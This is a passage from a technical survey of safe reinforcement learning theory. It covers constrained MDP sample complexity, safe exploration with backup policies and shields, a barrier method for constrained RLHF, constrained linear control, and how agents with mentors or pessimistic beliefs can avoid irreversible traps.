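| Discounted, one constraint | Queries | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) |
| Episodes of H steps | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) |
| Average reward | Queries | SA(B+h)/ε² | SA(B+h)/(ε²ρ²) |
| Discounted, m constraints | Queries | mSA/((1−γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) |

In the average-reward case, B bounds the expected time before the system settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and h bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost in the long run. Average costs lie between 0 and 1, so ρ is already a fraction of the largest possible cost, and requiring strict safety multiplies the bound by 1/ρ².

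Wei and colleagues approximate the average by a discounted problem with γ close to 1. With B + h = 10 and ε = ρ = 0.1, their strict algorithm uses a horizon of about 128,000 steps, compared with 1,600 for the relaxed one. Both upper bounds assume that B and h are known and that the variance of discounted values stays within a certain limit under every deterministic policy. The lower bound matches the strict rate only for algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. For algorithms that adapt their sampling, the proof covers the lower bound's h term but not its B term.

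The returned policy is again a mixture, which matters more here because the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. If that policy breaks the constraint, no later draw will offset the violation. The guarantee makes most sense for an operator who runs many such systems and cares about their average.

With five constraints, the bounds of Buckley and colleagues are 5 times as large as with one for relaxed feasibility and 125 times as large for strict feasibility. The cubic growth comes partly from the grid of multipliers, whose size grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Cubic growth may not be necessary, since an earlier strict bound by Bai and colleagues grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. However, that bound contains 1/(1−γ)⁶ instead of 1/(1−γ)⁵. Ignoring constants, the newer strict bound is smaller for up to three constraints at γ = 0.9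 and up to nine at γ = 0.99. Adding a constraint may also reduce ρ, because a policy's slack is its smallest slack on any constraint.

All these bounds grow with the number of states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the relaxed and strict problems for linear CMDPs, where features describe the states, and again measures difficulty by the Slater margin.

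### Safe data collection with several objectives

A delivery robot may have to balance speed against battery life while staying within a safety limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for such problems that is also safe during training. It scores each policy by a smoothed version of its largest weighted shortfall from the best safe value of each objective. Suppose the best safe values are 10 for speed and 8 for battery life, with equal weights. A policy that achieves 7 and 7 has shortfalls of 3 and 1, and one that achieves 8 and 6 has shortfalls of 2 and 2. The method prefers the second because its largest shortfall is smaller, although both policies' values add up to 14.

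The algorithm, CSTRL, needs a strictly safe baseline with a known cost. In each episode it runs a main policy, plus one policy per objective to estimate that objective's best safe value. It applies the mixing rule to all of them, so their expected costs, averaged over the random draw, stay within the threshold with high probability. The same analysis covers limits on an episode's total cost and limits on single steps.

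After T episodes, the leading term of the bound on the gap to the best safe score is

(H²/d²) · H³ · √(S³A/T)

for a limit on total cost. The number of episodes needed for a gap of ε therefore grows as 1/(d⁴ε²), so halving the initial margin multiplies it by 16. The dependence on d may be an artefact of the proof, as the factor 1/d² was in the original bound for S-OPS.

CSTRL returns a single policy instead of a mixture. It averages how often the training policies take each action in each state, then derives the policy that produces these average frequencies. This policy's expected cost is the average of the training policies' expected costs, so it is safe if they were. However, the exact frequencies depend on the true transition probabilities, which the learner can only estimate.

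If the operators change the weights, CSTRL has to explore again. A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores once without any weights and then computes a safe policy for whatever weights the operators choose. Its bound on the number of episodes is H²S times as large, or 2,000 times for H = 10 and S = 20. With two objectives, CSTRL runs three policies per episode and PF-CSTRL runs one, so by these bounds alone, exploring once would take fewer samples only for more than about 670 different sets of weights.

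Li and colleagues also relax the assumption about the baseline. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it runs this policy until the measured slack clearly exceeds the possible measurement error, and training stays safe throughout. For H = 10, a margin of 1, a million episodes and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, this takes about 7,900 episodes. If the learner doesn't know a strictly safe policy, it has to find one in an initial phase that may violate the constraint. The total violation stays within a bound that does not grow with T, much as for CV-OPS in the previous section.

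### A barrier method for human feedback

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements replace a measured reward. The aim may be to make responses more helpful while keeping their average harmlessness above a threshold. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy used in training to meet this threshold, including the slightly altered versions that the algorithm tries out to see which changes help. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

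reward + η · (sum of the logarithms of the slacks)

As a slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit and pushes the policy back. The strength of this push is η divided by the slack, so with η = 0.1 it is 0.1 at a slack of 1 and 10 at a slack of 0.01.

In each update, the algorithm first asks people whether individual responses are acceptable and estimates the slack from their answers, using the lower end of the plausible range. It then alters the policy's parameters in many random directions and asks people to compare the resulting responses with the original ones. To reduce noise, both responses in a pair use the same random numbers, so they differ only where the altered policy makes a different choice. Finally, the algorithm limits the size of the update so that no slack can shrink by more than half.

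With high probability, every policy used in training is safe and the final one is nearly optimal. The main assumptions are:

- The developers know a starting policy with some slack on every constraint.
- Near the boundary, some small change to the policy increases all the nearly exhausted slacks at once.
- A known formula relates people's answers to the true quality of the responses.
- The value of a policy changes smoothly with its parameters, and the policies are flexible enough to come close to the optimum.

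For a policy with D parameters and a reward gap of roughly ε, the method needs about

1/ε⁶ + D³/ε⁵ sampled responses and 1/ε⁸ + D⁵/ε⁷ human judgements

Halving ε multiplies the leading terms by 64 and 256, compared with 4 for the methods that may violate the constraint during training. The increase is steeper because the best policy usually lies on the constraint boundary, so the slack shrinks to the order of ε. The algorithm divides by the slack, which magnifies errors, so it must measure the slack to within about ε². This takes about 1/ε⁴ responses per update over about 1/ε² updates, or 1/ε⁶ responses in total, and each response needs about 1/ε² judgements. An earlier barrier method by Ni and Kamgarpour, which observes rewards and costs directly, also needs 1/ε⁶ samples, so human feedback adds only the final factor of 1/ε².

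The leading terms do not depend on D, as Chen and colleagues stress, but the first term for responses is larger only if ε is below 1/D³, which is about 0.002 for eight parameters. For a model with millions of parameters, the terms with D would dominate at any realistic accuracy. The rates also omit a constant that shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. The guaranteed minimum slack is at most 0.083η for one constraint and about 0.00001η for three.

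The experiment compared ZO-LBPG with a method that raises a penalty after violations, on a synthetic problem with six states and three constraints. Over ten random seeds, about two thirds of the other method's policies were unsafe. ZO-LBPG had no unsafe policies but ended further from the optimum. The theorem does not explain this safety record, because its formula would give an uncertainty of more than 40 for each slack, even in the version with less noise, while the initial slacks were between 0.26 and 0.52. The experiment must therefore have used much smaller allowances for uncertainty.

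The second experiment trained eight parameters attached to a language model with 3 billion parameters, using simulated human judgements and three random seeds. ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 without any measured violation. The competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were unsafe. Its safe policies averaged 2.86, so the safety requirement does not explain most of the difference. ZO-LBPG's conservatism lowered its score by at least 0.12, about a quarter of the improvement that the competing method's safe policies achieved.

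## Regret when the dynamics are unknown and the states continuous

A learner in a small CMDP can count how often each action leads to each next state. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously almost never visits the same state twice, so its learner has to fit a model that generalizes to similar states and estimate how large the model's error could be. A shield that allows for this error blocks more actions than necessary at first and permits more as the model improves. Both the data and the backup policy affect how much this narrows the conservatism gap.

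### Switching to the backup policy

SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, keeps the expected cost of every training episode within a budget b. It needs a backup policy that is already safe, for instance one that the designers trained in a simulator with a generous allowance for error. At every step t, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. It hands control to the backup policy if

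c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗ · Q̄(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ b

Here Q̄(s, a) estimates the cost of taking the proposed action and following the backup policy afterwards. Once the backup policy takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends, whereas Bastani's shield returns control as soon as it accepts a proposed action.

Suppose the budget is 10 and a car has already incurred a cost of 4. The model predicts a further cost of 3 if the car takes the proposed turn and the backup policy then drives it home, but model error could add as much as 4. Ignoring discounting, the total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes over. If more data reduced the allowance for error to 1, the total would be 8 and the car could take the turn.

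The rule is safe because SOOPER allows an action only if the backup policy could take over next and still keep the expected total below the budget. If SOOPER rejects the next proposal, the backup policy takes over and keeps the expected total below the budget.

Searching all plausible models for the one with the highest cost would take too much computation. SOOPER instead simulates the backup policy in the average model and adds a cost at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. Wendl and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is never below the true cost if the true dynamics lie within the model's error range.

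### Planning in a simulated MDP

The learner trains inside its own model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the backup policy. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from that point, whereas SAILR uses a fixed penalty. If the backup policy would earn 30 and some permitted alternative would earn 50, training favours the alternative. As with SAILR, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the resulting problem.

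A learner that pursued only reward could stay where its model is already accurate. If the best route crosses ground that the car has hardly visited, the large allowance for error there will keep triggering the backup policy. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the simulated reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. The bonus makes the learner collect data even where it expects little reward, and these data loosen the rule for switching to the backup policy. Earlier methods explored to enlarge the certified region before they pursued reward, so their guarantees covered the final policy but not performance during learning.

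### The regret bound and its two parts

With high probability, every episode satisfies the constraint and the regret over N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N

The maximum information gain, Γ, measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. It is the most information that roughly N log N observations could provide about the dynamics, and it replaces the numbers of states and actions that appear in tabular bounds.

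The proof splits the regret of each episode into two parts:

V(safe) − V(learner) ≤ [V(safe) − V(safe, with switching)] + [Ṽ(best) − Ṽ(learner)]

V(safe, with switching) is the return of the optimal safe policy when it runs under SOOPER's switching rule. It is lower than V(safe) because the pessimistic rule sometimes triggers the backup unnecessarily, so the first bracket is the loss from backup use. Ṽ denotes values in the simulated MDP with the true dynamics, so the second bracket is the ordinary learning loss in a problem without a constraint.

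To bound the loss from backup use, suppose the agent follows the safe optimum up to some step and the backup policy then takes over. Let m be the smallest slack that can remain, whichever step that is. The rule can override the safe optimum only if the allowance for model error is at least m. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an override is therefore at most the average allowance divided by m. With m = 2, this bound is 25% for an average allowance of 0.5 and 2.5% for an average of 0.05. The probability of overriding the safe optimum, which SAILR's theorem does not determine, therefore shrinks as the model improves.

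The exponent 7/2 also comes from the loss due to backup use. The model's error range contains a factor that grows as √Γ. The bound on the ordinary learning loss contains the square of this factor and grows as Γ^(3/2)·√N, while the bound on the loss from backup use contains its sixth power and grows as Γ^(7/2)·√N. The bound on the loss from backup use also contains a factor of 1/m², so halving the slack m quadruples it.

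### How fast Γ may grow

The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For the ordinary learning loss alone, growth slower than N^(1/3) would be enough. How fast Γ grows depends on the kernel, which specifies how similar the dynamics are in different states and therefore how smooth they are. Standard results on Gaussian processes give the rates below, where D is the total number of state and action variables. The rates ignore constants and, for Matérn kernels, logarithmic factors.

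| Kernel | Growth of Γ | Is the regret bound sublinear? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | D log N | Yes |
| Squared exponential (very smooth functions) | (log N)^(D+1) | Yes |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | N^(D/(2ν+D)) | Only if ν > 3D |

With one state variable and one action variable, a Matérn kernel needs ν greater than 6 for the regret bound to grow more slowly than N. Practitioners usually choose ν = 3/2 or 5/2. For ν = 5/2, Γ grows as N^(2/7) and the bound as N^1.5, which is worse than the trivial bound of order N.

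Where the bound is sublinear, the theorem establishes that the loss per episode shrinks toward zero, but not that it does so within any practical time. For D = 2 and ignoring constants, Γ^(7/2)·√N falls below N only after about 2 trillion episodes with a linear kernel, and after more than 10⁴¹ with a squared exponential kernel.

### What the theorem assumes

The main assumptions are:

- The backup policy satisfies the constraint under every model that fits the initial knowledge. From every state, its true cost is no higher than that of the safe optimum.
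- The agent returns to a new starting state after each episode.
- The safe optimum lies strictly inside the constraint, though it may be arbitrarily close to the boundary. It also randomises its actions to some extent.
- The noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly at known maximum rates. The dynamics fit the chosen kernel, with a known limit on their complexity.

Wendl and colleagues note that if the backup policy incurs a higher cost than the safe optimum in some states, SOOPER converges only to the best policy from which the backup policy can always take over safely. For example, if the fastest route passes through a narrow gate where the backup policy tends to hit the posts, SOOPER may never use the gate, however accurate its model becomes. Better data remove the part of the conservatism gap caused by model error, but not the part caused by the backup policy.

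The proof also needs more than an optimum strictly inside the constraint, because the regret bound requires slack to remain after every possible course of events. For the robot that enters a left or a right room with equal probability, suppose that only the left room holds an object, that fetching it costs 1, and that the budget is 0.6. Always fetching the object costs 0.5 on average, so the safe optimum is strictly inside the constraint. But once the robot is in the left room, fetching would bring the cost of that episode to 1, so the switching rule always hands control to the backup policy. Wendl and colleagues infer a positive slack m from the condition on the average cost, and this example shows that the inference can fail.

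The backup policy must also randomise, because the proof uses data collected by that policy to evaluate actions that the safe optimum would take. The constant in the bound grows as the backup policy randomises less. For a single action between −1 and 1, the relevant factor can be as low as about 9 if the policy's standard deviation is 1, but it exceeds 10²¹ if the standard deviation is 0.2.

### Simulations and a race car

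Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with neural networks instead of kernels, so the regret bound does not cover the experiments. In five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, they trained the backup policy under slightly wrong dynamics and then continued on the correct ones. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two CMDP algorithms that do not guarantee safety during training, using five random seeds each. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks. It also improved on the backup policy at least as much as any competitor that stayed within the budget.

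Other tests varied parts of the method. When simulated episodes did not end at the switch to the backup policy, costs stayed high in two tasks, because nothing in training discouraged the learner from triggering the switch. When episodes did end there, switches became rarer during training. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the one the backup policy had trained on, a variant whose backup policy only braked was also safe but learned more slowly. Two variants whose learner started from scratch instead of from the existing policy did not converge within 200 episodes. Larger allowances for model error kept the cost further below the budget but lowered performance somewhat.

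The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup policy came from a simple physics simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the backup policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout, again over five seeds. A repeat of the test with a backup policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving had a similar outcome. None of these tests measured how far SOOPER remained from the safe optimum.

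### Two other shields that improve with data

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to finite MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, periodically rebuilding a shield from the data the learner has collected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies it to continuous systems, combining a learned model with a simple controller that can return the system to a safe region. Neither method has a regret bound, and their safety guarantees differ from SOOPER's.

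| | SOOPER | Adaptive probabilistic shield | Gaussian-process recovery shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required at the start | Safe backup policy and a range of plausible models | List of possible transitions | Linear backup controller and a region it never leaves |
| Limit applies to | Expected cost of an episode | Risk over the next 100 steps | Probability of failure during a run |
| Guarantee during training | Every episode, with high probability | None | Once the model's error estimates are reliable |
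| Typical early loss | Reward, while the backup policy often takes over | Reward, after the first rebuilding of the shield | Safety, until the model is accurate enough |

### Rebuilding a shield in a finite MDP

Brorholt and colleagues estimate a range for each transition probability and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if, under the worst probabilities in these ranges, the agent can keep its risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action passes, it permits the actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

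Only one of the three ways of estimating the probabilities, the one that uses Hoeffding's inequality, gives ranges that hold with a known probability after finitely many observations. Even this method does not limit the number of failures in training. The shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, and it may have to permit a dangerous action if all the alternatives are worse.

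A cautious shield can keep the learner from collecting the data that would loosen it, so Brorholt and colleagues let the learner ignore the shield and pick any action at random on 5% of steps. Another option is an optimistic shield, which uses the most favorable probabilities in each range. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it and an optimistic one permits it.

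They tested the method in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated every run 100 times. In most environments, it led to about as many violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. When the first new shield replaced the initial one after 1,000 episodes, reward dropped in three environments, then recovered over time. It dropped because the learner had adapted to the old shield's restrictions.

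The table shows how the interval between updates affected the final policy in two of these environments. In Antlion, an ant has to walk around a predator. In Gravity, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion: reward | Antlion: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 | 9.7% | −2.32 | 0.0% |
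| 500 | −10.46 | 11.0% | 2.95 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 | 4.5% | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 6.17 | 3.7% | 11.02 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 | 4.0% | 12.92 | 8.2% |

Frequent updates lowered rewards in both Antlion and Gravity. They also made the agent less safe in Antlion, but reduced the share of unsafe episodes in Gravity. Before the shield has any data, all actions look about equally dangerous, so the fallback rule allows many of them and the learner explores fairly freely. Early updates probably lower rewards by ending this phase while the estimates are still poor. In a third environment, however, updates every 500 episodes gave the highest reward.

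In Gravity, the shield built from the true probabilities led to a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The adaptive shield, updated every 1,000 episodes, had a similar failure rate but less than half the reward, so it still had much of its initial conservatism when training ended.

Caution about unknown probabilities did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the agent first found an imperfect route, and repeated visits narrowed the probability ranges there. This made the route look safer than less explored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. The final policy failed in about 8% of episodes.

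### Recovery with Gaussian processes

Goodall extends Bastani's test to unknown, noisy dynamics. A Gaussian process, which predicts both an average outcome and its uncertainty, models how the system moves. For each proposed action, the shield computes a region that should contain the next state with the required probability, then does the same for each later step under the backup controller. It accepts the action if all the regions are safe and the last one lies inside the set of states that the backup controller never leaves. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

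The failure probabilities allowed at each step add up. If each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% probability of staying safe. The guarantee requires reliable error estimates from the model and nearly Gaussian predicted states. It also requires a backup controller and a region for it that are valid for the true system, which is a strong assumption when the dynamics are unknown.

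Across ten tasks with five runs each, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training, although some occurred earlier while the model was still inaccurate. The table's comparison with dynamic model predictive shielding favours that method, because it had an exact model and a noise-free environment. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had no backup controller.

| Task | Return, Gaussian-process shield | Return, dynamic model predictive shielding | Return, CPO | Safe runs, CPO |
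|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Obstacle, second version | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Obstacle, fourth version | 15.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 92.4% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

In the pole task, both shields had far lower returns than CPO, which was unsafe in only 2% of cases. Part of this difference may be unavoidable if safety must be nearly certain, and the rest is due to conservatism or incomplete learning. We cannot tell from the returns how much each contributes.

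The result for the hopping robot looks good only because its reward is mostly for staying upright. The shield intervened at every step, so every action came from the backup controller rather than the learned policy. Goodall attributes such limits to the quality of the backup controller and the size of its verified region. More data about the dynamics would not have helped the learner in this case.

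### Keeping a linear system within limits

The theory is sharper for systems with simple dynamics. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard control problem in which a controller keeps a quantity near a target at low cost. Schiffer and Janson analysed a one-dimensional version with limits on the state in their 2026 paper. If x is the deviation of a room from its target temperature and u is the heating or cooling, then

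next x = a·x + g·u + noise

The learner knows the noise distribution but not the exact values of a, the share of the deviation x that persists, and g, the effect of the control u. The loss at each step is a weighted sum of x² and u². The system runs for T steps without a reset.

The constraint requires the expected next deviation, a·x + g·u, to stay between a lower and an upper limit at every step, with high probability over the whole run. If the noise is bounded, this is equivalent to a limit on the actual temperature. With limits of −2 and 1 and noise of at most 0.5 in either direction, the deviation always stays between −2.5 and 1.5. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can keep the actual deviation within fixed limits forever, but a controller can still limit its expected value.

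The benchmark is the best truncated linear controller. Such a controller applies u = −k·x unless the expected next state would then cross a limit, in which case it chooses u so that the expected next state equals that limit. Suppose a = g = 1, k = 0.5 and the limits are −2 and 1. If the room is 4 degrees too warm, u = −2 would give an expected deviation of 2, which is above the limit, so the controller applies u = −3 to bring it to 1. If the room is 4 degrees too cold, u = 2 gives an expected deviation of −2, which is allowed.

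This benchmark is stronger than the linear one in earlier papers, especially when the noise is unbounded, because the only safe linear controller is then the one designed to remove the whole deviation at every step, however much energy that takes. But even the best truncated linear controller is not necessarily the best safe controller.

### When safety-driven actions supply exploration

A plain linear controller can collect data forever without learning a and g, because the data determine only the combination a − g·k. For example, with k = 0.5 and a deviation of 1, it applies −0.5, and the expected next deviation is 0.5 whether a = g = 1 or a = 0.9 and g = 0.8. The two cases also match at every other deviation. Without a constraint, a learner therefore has to add deliberate variation to its actions, which lowers its reward.

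A controller that respects the limits breaks this pattern. At a deviation of 4, the truncated controller applies −3, so the expected next deviation is 1 in the first system and 0.9 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 in the second. Each time the constraint forces such a correction, the learner gets data that help it estimate a and g separately, without adding to its regret.

Schiffer and Janson use this effect in an algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For the first √T steps, the algorithm follows a controller known to be safe and adds small random variations. It can then estimate a and g to within about 1/T^(1/4). If T is a million, it explores for 1,000 steps and the error is about 0.03, ignoring constants. The algorithm then checks whether the noise is large enough to regularly push the system against its limits.

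If the noise is small, the algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller for its estimates and corrects it when safety requires. The excess cost of a slightly wrong controller grows with the square of the error, so the loss is about 0.001 per step and 1,000 in total. Safety corrections are necessary on about 3% of steps and add about 0.03 each, or roughly another 1,000 in total.

When the noise is large, errors cause more loss. To be sure of respecting a limit, the controller has to stay short of it by about the size of its error, and the loss at each step is proportional to this distance. An error that stayed at 0.03 would add up to a loss of over 30,000 in a million steps. But with large noise the system reaches its limits repeatedly, and the resulting data reduce the error as 1/√t, so the total loss is about 2,000. The algorithm updates its estimates in phases, each twice as long as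 the one before.

Earlier algorithms from 2019 and 2021 had regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million steps. They required bounded noise but also worked in higher dimensions. In a 2024 companion paper, Schiffer and Janson proved the T^(2/3) rate for any class of controllers that meets certain smoothness conditions, and √T if the noise is large enough. The later paper extends the √T rate to smaller noise for truncated linear controllers.

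The result requires the learner to start with a known range for each of a and g, because otherwise its first action could be unsafe. The learner also needs a starting controller that keeps the expected state inside the limits with a buffer of order 1/log T.

### Why the lower bounds elsewhere still hold

The constraint speeds up the estimation of a and g, but it does not push regret below √T. Without a constraint, an estimation error of 1/T^(1/4) is small enough for √T regret because regret grows with the square of the error. When the constraint binds, regret grows linearly with the error, so the learner needs the faster estimates just to reach the same rate. A known lower bound of order √T for the unconstrained problem also applies to the constrained problem in general, which includes cases with very loose limits. It does not determine whether regret could grow more slowly when the limits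 bind.

Zuo and Stradi's lower bound for safe learning in CMDPs, √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), also grows as √T. Its other factors are large only when the margins are small. Schiffer and Janson exclude such cases by requiring an initial buffer of order 1/log T, so the margins can add only logarithmic factors to their bound.

In the bandit problems where regret must grow in proportion to T, the actions are unrelated, so trying a safe action provides no information about the others. In the linear system, two numbers determine the effect of every action in every state. Observing a gentle correction near the target therefore helps the learner predict the effect of a strong one near the limit, and it can extend its safe range without ever taking an action of unknown risk.

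We don't yet know whether √T regret is possible in higher dimensions for every type of noise. Schiffer and Janson expect their result to carry over if one action can always bring the system back inside the limits and the limits are symmetric around the target. In many systems, one action is not enough. A drone that drifts sideways, for example, has to tilt and then needs time to slow down. With unbounded noise, it is not clear how to define safety for such a system.

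## What can be guaranteed when mistakes are irreversible

The learners in the previous sections could explore because episodes restarted, a safe baseline could offset a bounded cost, or safe actions revealed the effects of riskier ones. A learner with none of these advantages cannot be certain of both avoiding ruin and finding the best behaviour. Most results on this problem treat ruin as permanently low reward rather than as a separate safety constraint, so the true optimum is the policy with the highest total reward.

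### Two worlds that look the same

A rover on another planet collects 0.5 units of data per day on a plateau. It could drive down into a crater, but it could never climb out. In the good world, it would collect 1 unit per day there. In the bad world, it would break down at once and collect nothing more. The mission lasts 10,000 days, and the two worlds look identical from the plateau.

If the rover drives down after m days, its regret is 0.5m in the good world and 0.5(10,000 − m) in the bad one. These add up to 5,000, so every strategy has a regret of at least 2,500 in one of the worlds. Regret is 5,000 in the good world if the rover never drives down, and in the bad world if it drives down immediately. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because the sum is the same for every day. Doubling the mission's length doubles all these figures, so regret grows in proportion to T.

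*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) use similar pairs of worlds to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret without further assumptions.

If the designers thought the good world 90% likely, driving down would earn 9,000 units on average and staying would earn 5,000. Driving down is then a reasonable bet, but it guarantees nothing in the bad world. An agent can instead assign no probability and prepare for the worse of the two worlds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests such an agent on a bandit problem with a trap. When the world was fairly safe, the agent's regret was substantially higher than that of ordinary Bayesian agents.

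### Why asymptotically optimal agents take every risk

A weaker goal than sublinear regret is to behave optimally in the end, whatever happened before. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability one,

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history h grows. Both values are averages of discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and both start from the agent's current position. A rover that has broken down in the crater therefore meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

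Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this goal is dangerous. They make two assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Such environments may change over time, depend on the whole history and contain traps.
- In the true environment, no course of action brings the value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 in the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

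Under these assumptions, every event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability one either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring and, in that situation, some fixed, computable behaviour would cause the event within a set number of steps with at least some fixed probability.

Suppose the rover passes a frozen lake every week, and each crossing carries a 1% risk of breaking through the ice. If it stops crossing after 20 times, it can't be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. One such environment matches the real one until the 21st crossing and then gives the maximum reward forever. The rover's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes the 21st crossing in the other one either, and it falls short of the optimum there every time it passes the lake. The same argument works for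 any finite number of crossings, so an asymptotically optimal rover keeps crossing. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 crossings and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The rover can avoid this only by losing access to the lake, for instance because its wheels jam. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its actions can no longer lead to its destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before that became true. They prove a similar result for agents whose shortfall approaches zero only on average, provided the dangerous opportunity recurs in a positive share of all steps.

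The theorem does not apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. If the rover knew that crossing the lake never helps, it could stay off the ice and still be optimal in every environment it considers possible.

### Giving up the optimum

Designers can also drop the requirement of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to the reward staying at 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action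 starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent gets 0.5 less per step than it could from then on.

Giving up exploration does not ensure safety either. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that the agent's initial beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Mentee may still ruin itself when it acts on mistaken beliefs.

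Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells with many permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds a safety guarantee. The agent considers only its most probable models of the world, taking just enough of them to cover a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor would do sufficiently better under a random draw from the agent's beliefs, or when even the agent's best policy has a worst-case value of zero.

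Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly, except that all rewards stop once someone opens the valve. No observation can count against this model relative to the true one while the valve stays shut. If the model is among the top ones, opening the valve has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to open the valve is at most

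(1 − β)/w

where w is the model's initial probability. For w = 0.001, the bound is 1% if β = 0.99999, but it is 100% if β = 0.999, which rules nothing out.

The designers don't have to list the dangerous events in advance. The result covers every event that a program can detect within the computing limits of the agent's models, provided the true environment is among those models. Choosing a policy this way is intractable except with very simple models, so the agent is a theoretical ideal.

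The agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can outperform the mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. If the mentor tosses a fair coin between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to prefer the better one. But pessimism blocks new actions whether they are beneficial or harmful. If the mentor never enters the crater, a sufficiently pessimistic rover will probably stay on the plateau even in the good world.

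Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect more simply. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. With L = 1,000, a plan with a 0.5% chance of leading to a reward of −1,000 forever has an expected value of about −4, even if it otherwise earns the maximum reward. Long experience convinces the agent that familiar behaviour is safe, but it still assigns this risk to novel plans. If the best predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

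Their agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor for short periods at random times. For any fixed tolerance, the number of steps on which it falls short of the best mentor by more than that tolerance grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), whereas Cohen and Hutter gave no rate. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that a sufficiently simple event can happen for the first time only while a mentor is in control. Their bound, unlike the earlier one, does not depend on the complexity of the environment.

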